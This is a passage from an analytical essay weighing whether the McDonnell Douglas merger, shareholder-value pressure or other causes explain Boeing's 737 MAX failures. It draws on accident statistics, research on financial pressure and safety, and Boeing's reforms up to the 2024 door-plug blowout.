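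Boeing's financial goals became more explicit after the merger. In July 1998 Condit announced that long-term shareholder value was "the principal measure of our success" (Boeing (1998)). He wanted Boeing's shareholder returns to rank in the top quarter of leading manufacturers and its net profit to reach 7% of sales, though the company expected less than 2% that year. Under Shrontz, Boeing had cut costs to win back airlines and had given two executives special options as an incentive to raise the share price. Condit's goals went further because they applied to the whole company and treated shareholder returns as the purpose of the business.

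### McDonnell Douglas and the DC-10 cargo door

The common account also assumes that McDonnell Douglas put business goals ahead of engineering before the merger. The best evidence for this is the DC-10, a wide-body airliner that the company raced to fly before Lockheed's similar L-1011, beating it by ten weeks.

In June 1972, a badly latched cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The NTSB asked the FAA to make it physically impossible to move the door's locking handle into place unless the pins had engaged. McDonnell Douglas opposed an airworthiness directive, which would have been mandatory, and the FAA settled for a service bulletin, which airlines could ignore. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that several aircraft still had not been modified eight months later. An engineer at Convair, a subcontractor, warned in a memo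 that he expected the door to cause the loss of aircraft. His managers did not pass the warning on because they assumed that McDonnell Douglas already knew (Design News' *Designed for Disaster*).

On 3 March 1974, the same kind of door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had just left Paris. The cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables beneath it, and all 346 people aboard died, the same number as in the two 737 MAX crashes. McDonnell Douglas's records listed a modification to that aircraft's door that nobody had made. The FAA issued its first mandatory order on the problem three days after the crash, according to the NTSB. The official inquiry, as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, found that all the risks had been evident since the Windsor accident.

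Five years later an engine tore off another DC-10 at Chicago and 273 people died. Bad maintenance had cracked the engine's mounting, but the crew might have saved the aircraft if their warnings had worked. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* recounts that one of these, a second device that shakes the control column before a stall, was an optional extra that the airline had not bought. Maynard Pennell, who served on the expert panel that reviewed the accident, said that Douglas had met the letter of the rules but had been determined not to do more than they required. His remark is about the best evidence that McDonnell Douglas had a distinct attitude to safety, because he made it long before the merger could have influenced his view. However, he was a retired Boeing executive, and he added that this had not been a deliberate policy.

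Boeing also had a cargo door problem, on the 747. In March 1987 a Pan Am 747 returned to London because its door had partly opened in flight. The FAA ordered stronger locks in July 1988 and gave airlines time to fit them. On 24 February 1989, two months before one United Airlines 747 was due for the work, its door tore away near Honolulu and nine passengers were swept out and killed. The NTSB listed a lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA among the contributing causes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*. Boeing's record on cargo doors is somewhat better than McDonnell Douglas's because a mandatory order was in force before anybody died, although Boeing had also had fifteen years to learn from the Paris crash.

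In 1980, the panel that reviewed the Chicago accident advised every manufacturer to consider setting up an internal safety organization. Boeing's board adopted the idea in September 2019, so the company had operated without such an organization for the 17 years between that advice and the merger, and for 22 years after the merger.

There is better evidence that McDonnell Douglas had a distinct attitude to money. It made a record $207 million in the first half of 1993, excluding one-off items, although its sales had fallen 16%. It had cut overheads and pressed suppliers to lower their prices (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Stonecipher did not join until 1994, so these habits predated him. Several other contractors were making the same kind of cuts as defence orders shrank after the Cold War, and investors were rewarding them for it.

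### Airbus

Airbus is the obvious comparison because it competed with Boeing for the same orders and never merged with McDonnell Douglas. It began as a government-supported consortium of European manufacturers, and the governments of France, Germany and Spain still own about a quarter of its shares. Those governments want jobs and factories as well as dividends, so Airbus's managers have probably been under less pressure to pay out cash to shareholders. Airbus put new engines on its single-aisle jet at about the same time as Boeing and had no equivalent of the MCAS crashes.

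Airbus also had the easier task. The A320, designed in the 1980s, stands higher off the ground than the 737, which leaves more room for large engines, and it has always had computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. Airbus moved first, while Boeing had to respond within months or lose American Airlines. Even with a healthy engineering culture, Boeing would still have been trying to fit modern engines to an airframe from 1967.

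One Airbus accident closely resembles the MCAS failures. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched its nose down without warning, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that one of the aircraft's three air-data units had sent false angle-of-attack readings, and that the flight-control software had failed to filter them out. A manufacturer without Boeing's history can therefore also build software that pushes the nose down in response to bad data. But Airbus had given the computers three sources to compare, which makes the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor look worse. The A330 failure also needed an unusual pattern of errors, and the crew landed safely.

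Airbus has also been slow to act on warnings. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the crew stalled the aircraft. Airlines had reported icing in that model of sensor before, but European regulators ordered its replacement only after the crash. The company has had other management failures. Its A380 ran about two years late, largely because engineers in Germany and France had used incompatible versions of their design software and the wiring did not fit. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations. Partial government ownership did not guarantee good conduct, though none of these failures involved an aircraft as dangerous as the early 737 MAX.

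### Accident rates by aircraft family

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets through 2025 and counts *hull losses*, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged and never repaired. The rates below are per million departures. The 777 figures come from the previous year's edition because the newer one appears to contain a misprint.

| Family | Launched | Fatal hull losses | Fatal hull-loss rate | Rate for all hull losses |
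|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-9 | 1963 | 48 | 0.77 | 1.45 |
| 737-100/-200 | 1965 | 51 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| DC-10 | 1968 | 12 | 1.28 | 2.98 |
| MD-80/-90 | 1977 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 1981 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| A320 family | 1984 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 747-400 | 1985 | 6 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| MD-11 | 1986 | 6 | 1.86 | 3.41 |
| 777 | 1990 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 737 Next Generation | 1993 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
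| 787 | 2004 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A350 | 2006 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| A320neo | 2010 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | 2011 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

McDonnell Douglas's accident record looks less distinctive than the story of the cargo door suggests. The DC-9 has a slightly better record than the 737 that Boeing built to compete with it, and the next generations of the two aircraft have about the same record. The 717, the last Douglas design, has had no hull losses. The DC-10 and its derivative, the MD-11, have poor records.

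The 737 MAX's fatal accident rate is more than three times that of the 737 Next Generation, which Boeing launched before the merger and first delivered a few months after it. The MAX has the same rate as the 737s of the 1980s, but the Next Generation is the fairer comparison because flying has become far safer since then. Across all types, the fatal accident rate fell 60% between the last two decades.

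That ratio is very unstable, however. A year earlier Boeing had put the 737 MAX's rate at 0.41, and it fell because airlines flew the type about 2.5 million more times without another fatal loss. Two fatal losses in about 7.4 million departures are also compatible with a safe aircraft and bad luck. If the 737 MAX's true rate were the Next Generation's 0.08, there would still be roughly a one in eight chance of at least two fatal losses in that many departures.

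Counting only the flights before the grounding gives a very different result. If an average of 200 aircraft made five flights a day for 22 months, which is probably an overestimate, there were about 670,000 departures and 3 losses per million. At the Next Generation's loss rate, the chance of two or more losses in that many departures falls to about one in 700. These figures slightly overstate the danger because the count stops at the second crash. Still, the early 737 MAX was almost certainly more dangerous than its predecessor, as the investigations had already established without statistics.

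The two 737 MAX crashes are weak evidence about Boeing as a company, because they shared a cause and so reflect one design error. Judging the company's engineering would require counting designs, and only three major new models launched after the merger have entered service (the 787, the 747-8 and the 737 MAX). A design fault in the MAX killed people, as a fault in the design of the 737's rudder had before the merger. These numbers are too small for any statistical test to detect a change in culture.

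The rates also include accidents that have nothing to do with design. The A350's rate, which is worse than the 737 MAX's, comes from a single collision with a coast guard aircraft on a runway in Tokyo in 2024. Everyone on board the A350 escaped, but five people on the other aircraft died. The 787's rate is zero because Boeing left out Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. The official category for that accident was still "unknown or undetermined" when the summary appeared in April 2026. If the 787 had made five million departures, including the crash would raise its rate from zero to 0.20.

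### Other changes in the same years

Four developments in the wider industry could have pushed Boeing towards the 737 MAX even without the McDonnell Douglas merger. The earliest was deregulation, which let American airlines set their own fares and routes after 1978, and they began to compete on price. Useem wrote that aviation's mantra of "higher, faster, farther" gave way to "cheaper, cheaper, cheaper". This helps explain why Southwest, a low-fare airline that flew one type of aircraft to save money, was keen to avoid simulator training. But cheap fares alone do not produce bad aircraft, since Boeing launched the 777 twelve years after deregulation.

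The spread of shareholder value is a more serious rival explanation, because it could account for almost everything that people attribute to McDonnell Douglas's influence. *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering* observes that management tools change with the times, and links the spread of American ones to the strength of the country's economy and stock markets. One analyst told Useem in 2000 that Boeing was where corporate America had been in the late 1970s or early 1980s. If he was right, Boeing was late to a national trend and would probably have followed it without the merger. The merger may then have affected mainly the timing, by giving investors an impatient ally as Boeing's president.

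Executives trained at General Electric are part of the same trend. Stonecipher had spent most of his career there, and many American boards were recruiting from the company at the time because its share price had done so well. Boeing did not need the merger to hire McNerney, another former GE executive, in 2005. Stonecipher, however, arrived through the merger, and Boeing had always promoted its own people, so it seems unlikely that it would otherwise have chosen an outsider for its second-highest post in 1997.

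Wider delegation by the FAA matches the timing of Boeing's problems less closely than critics of ODA sometimes suggest. Manufacturers' staff were already doing 94% of the approval work by about 1980, according to a book that The Air Current quotes, and Boeing won approval for the 777 under that system. ODA changed who controlled those staff, many of whom the FAA had previously appointed individually and dealt with directly. This change came between the 777 and the 737 MAX, so it could explain why Boeing's representatives did not take their doubts about MCAS to the regulator, but not why Boeing's engineers designed MCAS as they did.

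No other American manufacturer faced all four of these causes without merging, so comparing Boeing with another American company cannot separate their effects from the merger's. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and the merger removed Boeing's last American competitor in large jets. Airbus is the only other company of comparable size, but it differed from Boeing in its owners, regulator and product.

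### The years between the merger and the crashes

The Lion Air crash came more than twenty years after the merger, but the decisions that made the 737 MAX dangerous date from 2011 to 2016. Boeing also launches new airliners so rarely that a change in its engineering would have had few chances to show. Its first all-new design after the merger was the 787, which it launched in 2004 and regulators grounded in 2013 over its batteries. If the merger did weaken Boeing's engineering, problems on the 787 and then the 737 MAX are about as early as anyone could expect to see the effects. Other causes are also possible, because the rise of Airbus and the introduction of ODA happened in the same period.

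The chief executives at the merger and at the crashes were both engineers, while two lawyers, William Allen and Shrontz, ran Boeing when it launched the 707, the 747 and the 777. This doesn't fit the popular account that engineers lost control of Boeing to businessmen in those years. It also suggests that an engineering degree at the top did not protect passengers, since the 777 was not the troubled aircraft.

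Experience with airliners may matter more than a degree. Shrontz had run the division that built the 707, 727 and 737, and Condit had led the 777 programme. McNerney and Muilenburg, the chief executives who oversaw the 737 MAX's development, had never been responsible for building an airliner. McNerney came to Boeing from 3M and had earlier headed General Electric's jet-engine business, while Muilenburg had spent most of his career on the defence side. That might have made them slower to ask the right questions, although the people who decided how MCAS would work were several levels below them.

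## Statistical studies of many companies under financial pressure

Boeing alone provides too few cases to test statistically whether financial pressure makes products less safe, but researchers have tested this on hundreds of other companies. Disasters are usually too rare for such tests, so researchers mostly study product recalls, workplace injuries and minor accidents.

### Stock options and product recalls

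A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a price agreed now, so he gains if the share price rises but loses nothing if it falls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, tested whether companies that pay their chief executives more in options have more recalls. According to Public Citizen, they studied companies with sales and assets of at least $10 million in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. The lead author explains in Romanek's *Consumer Safety* (2015) that they averaged the share of options in each chief executive's pay over two years, then looked for recalls in the following year. An increase in options from 25% to 75% of pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall, according to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, a 10%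 chance of a recall would become 13.5%.

The stock options were granted before the recalls, so the recalls cannot have caused them. But a board that wants fast growth may grant many options, hire a risk-taking chief executive and approve rushed products. In that case, the options would reflect the board's priorities rather than cause the recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety because managers decide on voluntary recalls themselves, so a company that conceals defects can look safer than an honest one. A count of recalls would have missed, for example, an alert that did not work on most of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which the company knew about for more than a year before the Lion Air crash.

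The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, according to NC State. Perhaps they cared more about the company's products, which would be a higher *v* in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Or perhaps they already owned so many shares that a few more options made little difference to them.

This is the pay research most relevant to Boeing, because the performance shares the company introduced in 1998 worked much like options. They rewarded executives for a higher share price, and executives lost nothing if it fell.

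### Earnings forecasts and injuries at work

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors can punish a company severely for missing a forecast. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at companies that had met the forecast or just beaten it with injuries at companies that had missed it or beaten it comfortably. According to UCLA Anderson Review, "just" meant by no more than two cents a share. The reasoning is that companies this close to the target are the most likely to have strained to reach it.

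The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that only just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, according to OHS Insider. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, the gap was 5–15%. Injuries were associated with both heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. A surge in orders could also explain part of this pattern, since it would help a company meet its forecast and tire its workers.

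The effect was smaller in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts. Boeing has strong unions and a large defence business, so on these results its factory workers should have been better protected than most. That protection would not necessarily extend to passengers, because a union that bargains over factory injuries may have no say in how many sensors a flight-control system uses.

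In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. These companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. The finding on analyst coverage is compatible with more injuries at companies a cent short of a forecast, because such a shortfall is temporary, whereas having many analysts is a lasting condition. If both results are right, the danger comes from a particular target that is just within reach.

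Airlines show a similar pattern. Madsen studied 133 American carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. For every 10% that its results were above or below the goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%, according to BYU. This suggests that Boeing could have cut corners even while profitable, since its leaders kept promising investors more than it was earning. But nobody has worked out how close Boeing was to its targets when engineers made each decision about MCAS.

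### Low profits, debt and accidents

An earlier study of airlines reached the simpler conclusion that less profitable ones have more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse precisely, so she counted all accidents and related them to the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Using the previous year's margin kept the cost of an accident from distorting the profits used to explain it.

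Rose's model calculates an airline's expected number of accidents by multiplying its departures by an accident rate that depends on its margin, average flight length, experience and other conditions. In the basic version of the model, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated effect was larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between well-run and badly run airlines.

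Rose found no clear effect of profits on accidents among the six largest carriers. In her separate data on less serious incidents, the large carriers reported slightly more of them when profits were higher, which may partly reflect how willing they were to report. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA might watch them more closely. Boeing is a very large company, so the results for small airlines are a poor guide to it.

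Debt can create a similar shortage of money. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. Their better evidence comes from two sudden, industry-wide drops in cash flow and from the start of the financial crisis, when companies with more debt falling due later had more recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of product failures, since a company short of cash may also be slower to announce one.

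Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, avoided that problem by using government data on injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009. An increase in debt of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ, went with about 5.6% more injuries the following year. They then looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow and not others':

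- In 2004, a temporary tax break made it cheaper for American companies to bring home foreign profits.
- In 2007 and 2008, the financial crisis cut off funds.
- During the 2000s, the price of oil swung widely.

For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the change in injury rates at affected workplaces with the change at similar workplaces that were not affected. Their estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8–12%. Some unseen difference between the companies could explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain all three, because each event affected mostly different companies.

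Not every study has found debt harmful. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules, although the sample was small and a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* reports that higher debt was associated with more product failures in the United States but fewer in China, where creditors have much more trouble enforcing their claims. Debt may cause harm only when managers expect to have to repay it.

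The research on debt also fits Boeing's later problems better than it fits the 737 MAX. Boeing had plenty of cash when the MAX entered service, and it took on much of its debt after the crashes. Overspending on the 787 might count as a cash shortage in 2011, but it does not explain why the MAX's MCAS software relied on a single sensor.

### New owners and mergers

Around the turn of the century, utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete in the electricity market. If the profit motive generally erodes safety, these reactors should have become more dangerous. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, and found that safety had improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors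 in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that profit-seeking owners made the reactors less safe.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns a lot of money while it runs and nothing while it is shut, so its owner has good reason to avoid safety problems. In her 2014 summary, she stresses that this incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Boeing had no such incentive with MCAS, because the FAA did not understand the system well enough to object.

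Researchers who studied deregulated airlines, railways and Britain's nuclear industry also found no widespread lapses, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They were more worried about rapid changes in management, staffing and corporate structure, which they thought could damage safety culture.

Evidence on mergers is mixed. *Beyond the shareholders* (Golubov, 2025) reviewed research on how mergers affect people other than shareholders and found no general harm to customers, though most of the studies measured prices or share prices, not safety. In one study of 88 mergers between makers of consumer goods, the two companies' products became more similar in quality and prices fell.

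The most troubling findings in Golubov's review come from Eliason and colleagues (2020), who studied about 1,200 American kidney dialysis centres that larger chains took over between 1998 and 2010. After the takeovers, the centres gave patients higher doses of drugs that brought in generous payments, replaced skilled nurses with technicians, and put fewer patients on the waiting list for a transplant. More patients went to hospital and more died. People say something similar happened at Boeing, where a new management's priorities are said to have affected the product and led to deaths. But the dialysis chains were the buyers and could impose their methods, whereas McDonnell Douglas, which supposedly passed its habits on to Boeing, was the company being bought.

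Golubov cites a study of a thousand American mergers in which 88.6% of the acquired company's senior managers left. Boeing's merger was unusual because several of McDonnell Douglas's senior managers rose to the top of Boeing. An average over mergers in which most of the acquired managers left is therefore a very poor guide to Boeing's.

Feng, Tunyi and Tolikas (2026), in *M&A-Induced Shifts in Earnings Management*, found that after a merger, American buyers relied less on accounting choices to improve their reported earnings and more on changing their operations, for instance by postponing spending. The shift was greater at complex companies and those under closer scrutiny from analysts, and Boeing fit both descriptions. These findings suggest that mergers could lead to corner-cutting, but the study did not measure safety, so it does not show whether such changes made products less safe.

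### Employees' views of their managers

Culture is harder to measure than debt or options. *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) used surveys that asked employees how strongly they agreed that "Management's actions match its words". The 2013 version of the paper covers 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees. Companies whose employees rated their managers' integrity more highly tended to be more productive and more profitable. The values companies advertised on their websites had almost no relation to performance, and an early draft also reported no relation between those values and the ones employees and managers held.

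Publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, which is a small gap. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of public companies would still score above the average private one. To test whether going public causes a decline, the researchers had only two companies with surveys from before and after their shares were first sold to the public. Integrity fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

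Some of the results do not fit the view that shareholder value corrodes culture. Integrity was lower at companies with a large shareholder, as that view predicts, but it was higher where more of the chief executive's pay varied with performance. The companies studied had applied for a place on a list of the best employers, so the sample probably left out the worst workplaces. Workers who like their jobs also tend to rate everything highly. The researchers corrected for this using answers to an unrelated question, but some effects were more than twice as large with one choice of question as with another.

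Boeing was publicly traded long before the 1997 merger, so the difference between public and private companies cannot explain a change after it. Believing that managers keep their word also does not make anyone check a failure analysis more carefully.

### Separating incentives from culture

An ideal experiment would randomly assign different pay schemes to similar companies, leave their managers in place and observe the results. Nobody has done this with chief executives, so researchers look for comparisons that come close.

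| Comparison | Example | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies | Guiso and colleagues | Coincidence | Whether culture shaped the company's finances or the reverse |
| One company in different years | Rose | Lasting differences in culture | Culture that changes along with profits |
| Plants with new owners and plants without | Hausman | Nationwide trends | Whether new incentives, managers or values made the difference |
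| Companies that an outside event hit and similar ones that it missed | Cohn and Wardlaw | Managers choosing finances to suit their values | Whether culture changed how companies responded |

Cohn and Wardlaw come closest to separating the effect of money from that of culture. They used swings in the price of oil, which do not depend on what a company's managers believe and happen much faster than a culture usually changes. If injuries rise after such a swing, money is the most likely reason. However, they isolated the effect of a shortage of money, which is different from a bonus for making more of it. The effect of pay is harder to isolate, because boards choose pay schemes and may choose them for the same reasons that they choose reckless managers.

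A better study would measure culture before an outside event reduced companies' cash. If companies whose employees trusted their managers then kept injuries lower than other companies that lost as much cash, that would indicate that culture has an effect of its own. Separate studies contain the necessary kinds of data, but none of them combines the data in this way.

### How much the averages say about Boeing

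Statistical studies of many companies give limited support to the idea that financial pressure can reduce safety. The effects are mostly modest and vary with the regulator, the size of the company and the kind of pressure.

These effects are modest, as a rough calculation shows. Even if stock options caused the whole 35% increase in recalls, about 100 of every 135 recalls at companies that paid their chief executives mostly in options would have happened anyway, so the options would account for roughly a quarter. For Caskey and Ozel's figure of about 12% more injuries, the share is about a ninth. Someone who knew only that Boeing was under financial pressure and that one of its aircraft had a fatal flaw should therefore guess that the pressure was probably not decisive.

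The effect on disasters could be larger, since Rose's estimate was larger for fatal accidents alone than for all accidents, though much less precise. The effect could also be smaller, because a company may skimp on training factory workers and still take great care over anything that could bring down an aircraft. Boeing's e-mails and minutes are much better evidence than any average across companies, because they record the reasons people gave for particular decisions.

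## Boeing's reforms since 2019 and their results

Boeing's reforms since 2019 offer a partial test of how the company behaves under different rules and rewards, which averages across many companies cannot show. Its directors changed who engineers report to, set up new safety bodies and tied executive pay partly to safety. In 2025, a new chief executive launched a campaign about values. If the structure-first reading is right, the changes to authority and pay should have had more effect than the campaign. The regulator also changed its behaviour in these years, which makes the other-causes reading harder to test.

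### The reforms of 2019 to 2022

In April 2019, a month after the second crash, a committee of Boeing's directors began to review how the company designs aircraft. The board adopted the committee's main proposals later that year. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by a panel of outside experts, lists these proposals and the reforms that followed.

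| Year | Reform | What it mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive | Structure |
| 2019 | Permanent board committee on safety, and a product safety organization that reports to it and to the chief engineer | Structure |
| 2019 | "Speak Up", an online portal for confidential reports | Structure |
| 2019 | Directors consult the safety committee when they judge executives' performance | Incentives |
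| 2020 | Board can reclaim bonuses from executives who break safety rules or negligently supervise someone who does | Incentives |
| 2020 | "Seek, Speak & Listen", a campaign to encourage employees to raise concerns | Values |
| 2021 | Company-wide safety management system begins operating | Structure |
| 2021 | Boeing separates the ODA unit from its design engineers and business units | Structure |
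| 2022 | Ombudsperson for employees who do certification work for the FAA | Structure |

Boeing's first response to the crashes was therefore mostly the kind of reform that Andrew Hopkins recommends. The changes to pay were much weaker. In 2022, product safety made up a third of an operational score weighted at 15%, or about 4% of executives' annual bonus, so an executive who did well on everything else could lose the safety portion and still receive nearly all of the bonus. To receive their long-term awards, executives had to complete a training course on the safety management system.

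The safety management system has a longer history than the table suggests. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it supported such systems but expected little benefit to its own safety and wanted them to be voluntary. In December 2015 it promised to adopt one as part of a settlement over alleged lapses in quality and certification, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Managers approved the redesign of MCAS three months later. The FAA did not accept the finished system until December 2020, and the system began operating the following June. A company can thus have a safety structure on paper for years before it affects anyone's work, and people who favour structural reform have to allow for that delay.

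### The expert panel of 2024

In 2020, Congress passed a law ordering an independent review of Boeing's safety management. The review panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, first met in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions. They held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and Boeing employees, who ranged from factory workers to a director.

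Boeing arranged the logistics, and some interviewees said that its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. That probably made interviewees more cautious, so their criticisms deserve more weight and their praise somewhat less. The panel's members had signed confidentiality agreements and published no figures from the surveys, so readers cannot compare the results with Boeing's 2016 and 2019 surveys of its authorized representatives.

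The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its best-known conclusion is that Boeing's senior management and other employees had a "disconnect" on safety culture. Boeing's leaders described a "safety journey", but many employees did not know about the company's safety-culture programme or what it was for. The panel asked for evidence that Boeing put safety first, but found no objective evidence that matched the company's description of itself.

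Some of the panel's criticism is about vocabulary. It faulted employees for not knowing terms such as "just culture", which means treating honest mistakes fairly while still disciplining reckless behaviour, but a mechanic who has never heard the term may still report a missing bolt. The handling of reports is more worrying. Managers who decided on pay and promotions could also have to investigate safety reports from their own staff. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their bosses, but the panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded or resolved the concerns they raised. People who filed reports did not always hear what came of them. The panel remarked that Boeing had paid attention to "Speak" and little or none to "Seek" or "Listen".

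The panel's findings on the ODA unit are the best evidence so far about a single structural reform. The unit's more than 1,000 employees, now called unit members, do certification work for the FAA. The panel concluded that moving the unit away from the business managers had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. Managers could still affect unit members' salaries and the order in which they would be furloughed, or temporarily laid off. Some unit members who had raised concerns said that their bosses had begun to treat them differently or that they had received new assignments they had not asked for.

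The reorganization was also incomplete. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. None of the written procedures the panel reviewed explained how to work under the new arrangement. Company supervisors, who influenced the engineers' pay and careers, also helped assess the engineers' work for the FAA every year.

This pattern fits the structure-first reading well, because protection improved where authority had moved, while people whose pay was still controlled by the old managers remained afraid. However, the panel assessed opportunities for retaliation and did not count cases of it. Boeing gave the panel no measures of whether its changes to the unit had worked, and the panel concluded that the company was not monitoring those changes. No comparable study of the unit exists from before 2021, so the evidence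 of improvement is the panel's professional opinion.

*Human factors* is the study of how people interact with machines, including how quickly a pilot will recognize a fault. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, its human-factors specialists worked closely with pilots and engineers around Seattle, and the panel called their work the "gold standard". The panel found that their influence declined after the merger because of reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the headquarters move. This finding comes closer than the crash investigations did to connecting management decisions after the merger with the mistake behind MCAS, a false belief about pilots.

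The link between these changes and the 737 MAX is still uncertain, because the panel did not date most of them or say that they affected the aircraft. Boeing had also misjudged what pilots could do about a jammed 737 rudder, and it defended that judgement into the 1990s, not long after the period the panel admired. If the panel's finding is right, though, it supports an explanation based on Boeing's structure more than one based on its culture. Boeing's engineers would have become worse at predicting pilots' behaviour because the people who knew most about it had scattered or left, regardless of what anyone believed about profit.

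### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a *door plug* blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 six minutes after it took off from Portland, Oregon, as Alaska Airlines flight 1282. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage that some versions of the aircraft use for an exit. The blast of air pulled a teenager's shirt off. Two passengers who had checked in for the seats beside the plug arrived late and missed the flight. All 177 people aboard survived, and eight had minor injuries.

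The door plug that blew out was missing all four bolts that should have stopped it from moving upwards. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), somebody at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that contractors could repair some rivets, and somebody closed it the next day without the bolts. Boeing's rules required a written record whenever workers removed a part. Nobody made that record, which would have triggered an inspection. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over the aircraft's first 154 flights. Boeing's engineers later found that either of the two lower bolts alone would have held it in place.

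The accident resulted from a manufacturing failure, whereas the 2018 and 2019 crashes resulted from a design. The NTSB attributed it to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed weak supervision by the FAA as a contributing factor. Nobody on duty when the plug was opened had opened one before. Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long, and more of it covered when workers did not need a record than when they did. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. One executive said it had become steadily more complicated because the company added clarifications each time workers failed to follow it.

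Between January 2019 and April 2024, Boeing employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction on part removals. From 2018 to 2023, Boeing and the FAA also dealt with 16 formal compliance problems that involved it. In June 2023 Boeing began a risk assessment of part removals under its new safety management system. The assessment was still under way three months later, when the bolts were removed from the door plug.

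The NTSB called the system "immature" and said that it had not identified the risk of such an error. That is slightly unfair, since Boeing had identified the right procedure as a concern but was too slow to fix it. Neither a fear of speaking up nor ignorance among senior managers explains the accident very well, because those managers knew about the problems with both the instruction and the training.

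The workforce's inexperience explains more. Boeing lost many long-serving workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and from 2022 it hired quickly to raise production. Many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme said that about half the workforce had more than ten years' experience a decade earlier, compared with 25–30% at the time of the investigation. The pandemic had nothing to do with McDonnell Douglas, so this supports the view that Boeing's problems had causes other than the merger. But Boeing's managers chose to speed up production with a less experienced workforce, and they did not assess the risk.

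The NTSB decided that it could not judge Boeing's safety culture, although people often cite the door plug blowout as proof that the culture had not changed. The board interviewed 15 factory workers, inspectors and front-line managers, and none could explain what a safety management system was. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most thought it was a normal part of the job. Some trusted their managers, while others feared reprisals. To get a larger sample, the board prepared a survey for 1 October 2024. About two weeks earlier, the machinists' union went on strike, leaving the factories almost idle for seven weeks. The board then dropped the survey because it thought the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. Instead, it recommended that the FAA appoint an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

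### Changes in the factory

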